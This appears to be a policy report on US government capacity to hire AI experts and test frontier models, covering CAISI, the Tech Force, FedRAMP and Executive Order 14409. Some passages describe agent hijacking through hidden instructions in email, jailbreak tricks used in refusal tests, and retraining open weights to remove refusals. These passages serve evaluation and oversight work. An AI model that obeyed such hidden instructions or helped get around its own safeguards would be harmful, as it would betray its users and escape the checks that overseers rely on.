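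An IPA assignment can avoid the pay cap because the person may stay on the home organisation's payroll. Ordinary companies cannot lend staff on IPA assignments, so a company engineer would first have to take a job at a university or another eligible organisation. Section 208 applies to assignees while they work in government, so a professor on loan to an agency could not help decide on a grant to the professor's own university.

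### Staff cuts and the US Tech Force

While agencies were trying to attract specialists, the Trump administration was reducing the workforce. About 317,000 employees left federal service in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to OPM figures in FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. OPM had wanted agencies to hire one person for every four who left, but they hired closer to one for every five.

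Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the administration pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their jobs. In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, closed 18F, an in-house team that built software and advised other agencies on technology projects.

Most of the 20,000 were probably not AI researchers, and no published count shows how many understood frontier models. Their departure still matters for AI because an agency needs ordinary software engineers to connect a model to its data, security staff to approve the connection, and contract specialists who know what they are buying. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity also applies, because the people who left knew how their agencies worked and new recruits have to learn it.

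Agencies have filled some of the vacancies. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an analysis of the programs, which paid employees for a period after they agreed to resign. OPM disputed the findings and pointed out that, by the same analysis, agencies had not replaced about 85% of those who left. If both numbers are right, roughly 137,000 people left under the programs.

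OPM, the agency in charge of federal hiring, has also lost staff. Its inspector general named staffing losses among the agency's top management problems for fiscal 2027, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. It planned to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, mostly at General Schedule grades 13 and 14, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), OPM particularly wanted people with skills in AI, software engineering and data science.

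The programme tries to fix some weaknesses of ordinary hiring. Candidates go through a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview. OPM then puts those who pass on a list that all participating agencies can hire from (Federal News Network, 2026). An agency can add its own interview but does not have to start from the beginning.

Even so, progress was slow. By late May 2026, two months after the original deadline, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work. Kevin Hennecken, who leads the programme, hoped to have 300 to 500 by the end of summer (FedScoop, 2026). About 60 had started by June. By November 17, more than seven months after the deadline, the number had reached about 500, half the original goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). OPM says it will reach 1,000.

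Some federal officials have blamed older hiring procedures. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that it still took a long time to bring a selected candidate on board. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. Waterman was temporarily put on administrative leave over the post.

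The Tech Force has still recruited faster than its predecessors. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in the year from October 2023, while the last cohort of the U.S. Digital Corps, a similar programme, had 70 fellows. But the Trump administration's cuts created much of the gap the Tech Force is trying to fill. The Tech Force has recruited about one person for every 40 technology employees who left, and those who started this year are due to leave in 2028.

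Federal technology hiring is also shifting towards the needs of particular departments. The Pentagon launched its own track in June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*), and Robles (2026) writes in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that more department-specific tracks are coming. Executive Order 14409 told OPM to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists by August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August OPM also told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and to aim for at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

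The emphasis on youth limits what the programme can do for frontier research. A good software engineer two years out of university can improve an agency's systems and may learn to test models well, but is much less likely to have helped train a frontier model or to know how its developer secures it.

The programme's partner companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, could supply that experience. They refer candidates and provide training, and FedScoop reports that they will also send some of their own workers into temporary government roles. This gives company employees access to a kind of temporary service that the IPA reserves for people from universities and nonprofits.

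Participants in the United States Tech Force can take leave from their employers and keep their shares, which raises conflict-of-interest questions, according to Wikipedia's *United States Tech Force*. Someone who expects to return to a cloud company may unintentionally favour its products because they are familiar. A vendor's employee may also learn about an agency's plans or a competitor's weaknesses before returning to the vendor.

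Section 208 deals with part of this by barring participants from working on a contract or test that would affect the company they plan to return to, unless they obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. But the agency has to notice the conflict, and broad choices about how to design a system can help a supplier long before there is a contract. By June 2026 the Tech Force had brought in only its first technologist directly from a partner company, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, so the objection was mainly about what the programme allowed.

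### Getting a commercial model to a researcher

Once the engineer starts work, they may want to run a commercial model on the agency's data. A federal employee generally cannot open an account with a credit card and accept the provider's terms within minutes, as someone outside government can. Standard online terms may, for instance, require the customer to cover the provider's future legal losses, and federal law forbids an agency to promise money that Congress has not appropriated.

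The agency first needs a contract. Suppliers usually compete for it, which protects taxpayers from inflated prices and stops officials from steering work to a favoured company. The agency can save time by ordering through a contract that GSA has already negotiated, often from a reseller rather than the developer.

Most frontier models run on a cloud service, so federal use of them generally involves the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Waterman directs. FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services so that every agency does not have to repeat the work. Under the traditional process, a provider documents how its service meets NIST security requirements, which number more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity. An independent assessor tests whether the service meets them, and officials review the evidence. GAO reported in 2024 that providers' estimates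 of the cost varied widely and reached millions of dollars.

A provider also usually needed a federal agency to sponsor its application. This was hard for a new AI company, because agencies were reluctant to commit to a service they could not yet use. The authorisation rules were meant to protect government data, but they favoured large cloud companies, which already had authorised services and experienced compliance staff. A developer could therefore reach agencies sooner by selling its model through one of these companies.

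In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written documentation with evidence that software can check automatically, such as whether a system encrypts its data. Its early pilots did not require an agency sponsor, and FedRAMP later gave priority to AI services. Automated checks can be repeated much more often than written assessments, so they may be better at catching a system that has become less secure. They are less useful for questions that need judgment, such as whether a provider's staff should be able to read a researcher's prompts.

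Even after a service has FedRAMP approval, an official at the agency using it must grant an authority to operate, which formally accepts the risk of using the service with that agency's systems and data. The official can rely on the FedRAMP evidence but must still consider what the researcher will do with the model, because summarising public papers is much less risky than analysing unpublished weaknesses in a power grid. Classified work needs a separate approval and usually a separate network.

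A researcher can avoid the cloud review by running a model with public weights on an agency computer, but the computer also needs an authority to operate.

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to simplify purchasing by negotiating prices for the whole government at once. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their AI assistants for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

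These prices removed cost as a reason to wait, but agencies still needed an authority to operate. A chat subscription is also a poor substitute for API access when a researcher wants to run thousands of automated tests. Companies often use nominal prices to win customers, and once employees have built their work around one company's assistant, the agency may find it hard to leave when the price rises. A deal can also end for other reasons, as Anthropic's did when the government excluded it as a supplier in 2026.

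GSA's March 2026 draft of its AI contract clause would have required suppliers to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose and barred them from training models on government data. It would also have restricted agencies to American AI systems. In the autumn, FedScoop described the response to the clause as "praise and concern".

A standard clause could spare agency researchers months of separate negotiation and keep developers from training their next models on sensitive prompts. It would also require developers to allow use of their models for any lawful purpose. Developers often forbid certain uses, and they would have to give up that control or lose federal customers. If a leading developer refused, researchers would have fewer models to study.

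### How far models move during a delay

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon, which can be compared with these delays. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

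Intelligence agencies report that their own vetting takes 9 to 12 months. If the length of task that the best AI model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 2.8 times during a ten-month wait, which is nearly a sevenfold increase. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when an engineer accepted a conditional offer, the best model on the engineer's first day would handle tasks of almost seven hours.

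By the same calculation, horizons would grow about 1.9-fold during the 101 days that an average federal hire takes. Reaching OPM's 80-day target would reduce this to about 1.7-fold. Horizons would grow about 4.7-fold during the 243 days that a defence contractor's employee waits for a Top Secret clearance. For classified AI work, faster clearances would therefore help more than meeting OPM's hiring target.

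This calculation illustrates a mismatch of pace and does not measure lost research. An agency does not lose six-sevenths of its results when a recruit arrives ten months late, because colleagues continue to work and the recruit may spend the time learning newer methods at a company. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the growth is weak evidence of how quickly models improve at biology or at operating laboratory equipment.

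The review's effect on purchasing depends on what the agency approves. If the authority to operate covers only one model, a ten-month review could leave researchers with a model that outsiders have stopped using. An approval for the whole service can stay useful longer because the provider may be able to add new models under it. The agency then has to decide how much to check each time the provider changes the model, since the new one may have capabilities the original reviewers didn't consider.

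## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a small federal testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a research unit inside NIST, needs frontier AI expertise more than almost any other federal office. It tests frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping to make chemical weapons. The most revealing tests require the developer's cooperation, and CAISI cannot order a developer to change a model or delay a release. In 2026 it lost two directors and most of its ability to speak publicly, for reasons that had little to do with federal salaries or security clearances.

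### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the office as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the renamed office would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security and foreign AI.

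The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, including measuring what models can do, researching model security, helping industry write voluntary standards and following AI progress abroad. IFP points out that the plan only recommends these tasks, so nobody is legally required to carry them out or pay for them.

In the autumn of 2026, the office took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

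The office's work has stayed broadly similar through its name changes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the office who said in the summer of 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration.

### Six small teams

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams. The Cyber team measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. The Chem/Bio team does similar work for chemistry and biology, including specialised models that design molecules. Agent Security tries to hijack AI agents, for example by hiding malicious instructions in an email that the agent will read. Frontier Assessment compares the general abilities of American and foreign models and works with developers on tests before release. Applied Systems studies people using AI in real jobs, and Partnerships manages agreements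 with companies and universities.

The office has sites in Washington and downtown San Francisco, where it is near several of the main developers and engineers it might want to hire. Most staff must work in person, and all must be US citizens. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring, although Applied Systems still took visiting researchers through a National Academies programme.

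Running these tests takes judgment. IFP explains that a model's score depends heavily on the software around it, which lets it use tools and try again after a mistake, so testers have to experiment to find out what the model can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Someone who has built such systems is likely to do this much better than someone who has only used them.

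CAISI does have some people of this kind. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on alignment, or how to make models do what people intend. Transformer reports that many people consider the office's technical staff among the best in Washington.

### What the developers agreed to

The 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Access after release is useful because a developer may change a model or its safeguards at any time, and users may discover abilities that nobody tested for.

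On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

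Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* mentions that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards. This may be the most valuable term. Commercial models usually have two kinds of safeguards. They are trained to refuse some requests, and separate software screens their inputs and outputs. If a model with safeguards scores badly on a hacking test, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill or the safeguards stopped it. An attacker who stole the model or found a way around the safeguards would be limited only by the model's skill.

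All this access is voluntary. According to its NIST page, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. That became a handicap in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 made the main federal test of cyber capabilities classified.

### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

CAISI also works with outside organisations that build tests. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, announced a partnership in early 2025. The two sides would design tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could decide whether to share their results with the government. Scale argued that without outside testers the government would have to build testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive to set up and probably still too small. Scale stood to benefit from this argument, though CAISI's later budget troubles support it.

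The two signed a joint research contract, a CRADA, in February 2025. Its first benchmark appeared in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, on subjects such as designing molecules, synthesising them and purifying the product. Each question is "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a graduate student with an experiment or someone trying to make a weapon. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. CAISI and other government specialists advised on the scope and how to classify the questions.

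Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. They answered about half correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. The average model alone did about as well as the graduates using AI, so if the questions were comparable, the graduates may have done little more than pass on the model's answers.

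The models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. Their ratings of each question's danger agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough protection. But it is hard to say how often a model should refuse these questions, since each was designed to have a legitimate use. A correct answer is also far from enough to build a working weapon, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

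The government gained a specialised test without recruiting the chemists who wrote it. But it waited 20 months for the first result, and much of the experience of building the test stayed with Scale. Scale also has a commercial reason to keep on good terms with the developers whose models it examines. Still, the CRADA produced a public result in a period when CAISI itself had largely stopped publishing.

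### How CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2

The best public example of CAISI's own work is its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the model's weights on June 16, 2026, so CAISI could download them without permission. CAISI finished the evaluation on July 8, only 22 days later.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how testers ran the model on cloud servers they controlled rather than Z.ai's own service. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure they had set the model up correctly. They then gave it a range of tests and compared it with American models.

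The hardest cyber test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the code and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each of 16 stages, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the new version.

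| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
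| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

*All scores are percentages.*

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by fewer than six points on the public programming test but by 36 on the private one, PortBench. One possible reason is that public questions and answers end up in training data, so a model can do well partly from memory. PortBench may also be harder, which would spread the scores out more. In either case, Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding looks generous, because the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The mathematics test had become too easy to separate the models.

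To put a single number on each model, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It assigns every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. A computer then finds the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results. For the overall ranking, these results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. The advantage of this method is that it treats a strong model's correct answer to a hard question as better evidence of its ability than another correct answer to an easy one. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of success on a task, a model 400 points stronger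 has about a 91% chance.

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights at the time. The single ability score is a simplification because it doesn't reflect differences in models' patterns of strengths and weaknesses.

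The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added well-known tricks for getting around refusals. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for similar help without stating a bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so tests like these show only how easily it can be misused without retraining.

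CAISI depended on the developers only for the American models' scores. It tested the hacking and other abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their screening software switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. An outside laboratory could have repeated most of the work on GLM-5.2 but not the comparison with the American models. The evaluation also suggests that a small team can produce useful results within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for examining a new model, if its tests are ready and the work is unclassified.

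### Staff and budget

News reports give CAISI's yearly budget as either $10 million or $15 million, and both can be right. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for agencies' computer systems. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million, the figure IFP and Transformer use. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives only the $10 million.

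The same difference explains why the Associated Press puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at eight times CAISI's, while Transformer says almost six. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American office. In its cost estimates, IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, which is a rough upper limit on the American office's staff because it leaves nothing for computing or outside contracts.

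The loan is temporary, so CAISI's funding would fall back to about $10 million in fiscal 2027 if Congress added nothing. The President has requested $27 million for that year. Officials prepared the request before Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed how good the newest models had become at hacking.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was out of the job within days. At the time, the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

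Accounts of Burns's departure differ. An unnamed Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The official gave no specific reason and did not mention Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reports that the White House removed him, four days into his tenure and partly out of hostility towards Anthropic.

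The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed the resignation, and another spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Raman had led NIST for only a few weeks. An unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman was already reviewing candidates. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

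If the appointment was temporary from the start, Fall's departure was less of a crisis than it looked. It still left nobody whose only job was to run CAISI at a time when its role was in doubt.

### The halt to publication

In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing its results within the government. The Journal linked the instruction to growing worry that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which recounts the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

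White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser could help attackers and reveal what the government knows about an unfixed flaw. But many of CAISI's findings carry little such risk. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, reports scores and methods without giving instructions for an attack.

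Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 30 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the National Security Agency's expertise and accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure. But he argued that other researchers and benchmark developers build on CAISI's public work, and that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

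The halt was not complete, because NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17, more than a month after the reported instruction. The administration may have eased the rule, or may never have intended it to cover Chinese models with public weights. But in November the Associated Press reported that the office had stopped publishing its research, and the July assessment was still the latest news item on CAISI's website.

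### A new line to the White House

CAISI formally reports to NIST's director, but White House officials have had a growing part in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information cited a White House official. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the office about six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. The White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy.

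In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Its statement referred instead to President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

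The administration's explanation is partly plausible. CAISI had played only a minor part in the year's most important decisions about AI. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models only days before the government restricted access to both in June, and Fall received a briefing on what that model could do. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House aides competed for influence over policy. Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little effect on the outcome.

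Executive Order 14409 also assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought a new group would repeat CAISI's work. The White House then left CAISI out when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. A direct line to the White House could give the office's technical staff the attention they had lacked, and perhaps more money.

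Political staff could soften or bury a finding before anyone outside sees it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could shape policy in the public's interest. There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a CAISI result, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

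### Independence from companies and from politics

Section 208 and the rules on selling shares deal with the financial interests of someone like Burns. They do not help when the administration distrusts a recruit's former employer. An agency that wants people who have trained frontier models can recruit from only a few employers. After April 2026, an Anthropic engineer considering a senior federal job had good reason to think it might not last.

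A reasonable argument against appointing Burns was that a director who had just left Anthropic could hardly run the office while staying out of every decision affecting Anthropic or its rivals. An agency can let someone else approve particular results, or it can hire company experts for technical posts and find a director elsewhere. CAISI has in effect done the second, with Christiano on the staff and directors from government science and universities. This kept valuable expertise in the office, but its directors had less direct experience of building the models.

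Companies have influence over CAISI even when none of their former employees work there. A developer that disliked a harsh report could delay sending its next model, and CAISI could do nothing about it. There is no sign that any developer has done this. OpenAI has publicly asked for more money and support for CAISI, possibly because it finds the tests useful. It may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator that could block its products.

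It is hard to tell from public documents how much CAISI has achieved with its access. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This could mean CAISI is worse at finding them, but the developers decide what goes into those reports, and CAISI may have shared its findings privately or in classified form.

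Politics did more visible damage to CAISI in 2026 than company influence did. The office lost one director and had its publications restricted because of politics, while the companies kept signing agreements. An administration that distrusts one developer could also use a testing office to punish that developer. Regular publication would help with both kinds of pressure, because other researchers could check whether CAISI treated an unpopular company unfairly or a favoured one too leniently.

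### Proposals to fund and codify the office

Congress has never set out CAISI's current duties in law, so an administration can change them or give them to another agency. Several proposals would give CAISI a firmer legal basis, more money or both.

| Proposal | Funding for CAISI per year |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 level, including the loan | about $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
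| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the most modest proposal, would write CAISI's existing work into law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The House Science Committee worked on the bill in late June 2026. Some members wanted more money, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do a little more of what it already does, slightly better. Writing that work into law might also help CAISI recruit, since few engineers will leave a company for an office that could disappear.

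Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making CAISI permanent. With Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, he drafted the much broader Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the office, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore the auditor's advice. Most Democrats opposed a separate part of the draft that would override state AI laws, and by July the bill as a whole had little chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

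IFP worked out its figures from the tasks in the AI Action Plan. Its $26 million version would run basic tests for the most serious risks but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The $84 million version would do everything in the plan. Most of the money would go to staff, and computing would add only about 8% to the cost of staff and overheads, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. IFP also notes that CAISI would have $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, but that comparison is not very useful because a test does not cost more in a bigger country.

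The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an enlarged office too, under the name "CAISI+".

CAISI could also get money beyond what Congress appropriates for it directly. NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over how to spend roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account, and other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships that bring in outside experts quickly. But if AI developers were among the donors, CAISI would depend on them for money as well as for models, so Congress would need to limit their donations and what those donations could fund.

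None of these budgets would have protected Burns's job, and a list of duties in law might not have either. Congress could also give the director a fixed term, or require CAISI to publish its unclassified results by a deadline unless a named official explains in writing why it should not. A publication rule would be useful even under a president who trusted the office, because developers would know in advance that CAISI would publish bad results.

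Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department. They worry that Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, conflicts with finding faults in a leading American industry. The Energy Department has supercomputers, agreements with AI companies and long experience handling secret information. But it also uses those companies' models heavily, so CAISI could end up testing products that its own department relies on.

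## Executive Order 14409 and the Anthropic dispute: who controls access to frontier models

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to get more control over frontier models in two ways. In February it tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business after the company refused the Defense Department's contract terms. In June it invited developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine their most capable models before release. The two efforts were somewhat at odds, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and Anthropic makes some of the models that are best at hacking.

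### How the executive order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to build a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The three are the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others. The three bodies must also consult NIST, CAISI's parent, which has no decision-making power in the process.

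A participating developer can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

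A developer could offer the government up to 30 days of access. An earlier draft, which President Trump abandoned in May, had allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, so if partners get it a few weeks before the public does, the government may have longer to find a problem.

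The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, and any government testing of it would depend on other agreements, such as CAISI's. The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

The benchmark is classified, which creates another difficulty. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it normally would on a federal standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give their models to an American signals intelligence agency. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a published benchmark would show attackers which abilities the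 NSA worries about and let developers train their models on the questions. But it also prevents outside researchers from finding the benchmark's mistakes.

The agencies' deadline was August 1. The order does not require them to publish the threshold, the names of participating developers or the list of trusted partners. On October 9 the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for trusted partners. Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI by then, but those agreements did not commit them to the NSA's process.

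### Gold Eagle

The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. AI models had begun to find flaws much faster than people could fix them, and several organisations might spend money scanning the same program. The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. The order gives it the job of dividing up the scanning, checking that reported flaws are real, deciding which are most urgent, and coordinating the release of fixes.

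At launch, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking software flaws from many industries, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was less clear how companies would join or how the government would protect what they reported. An unfixed flaw in widely used software is valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services, so a central store of them is an attractive target. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* concludes that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

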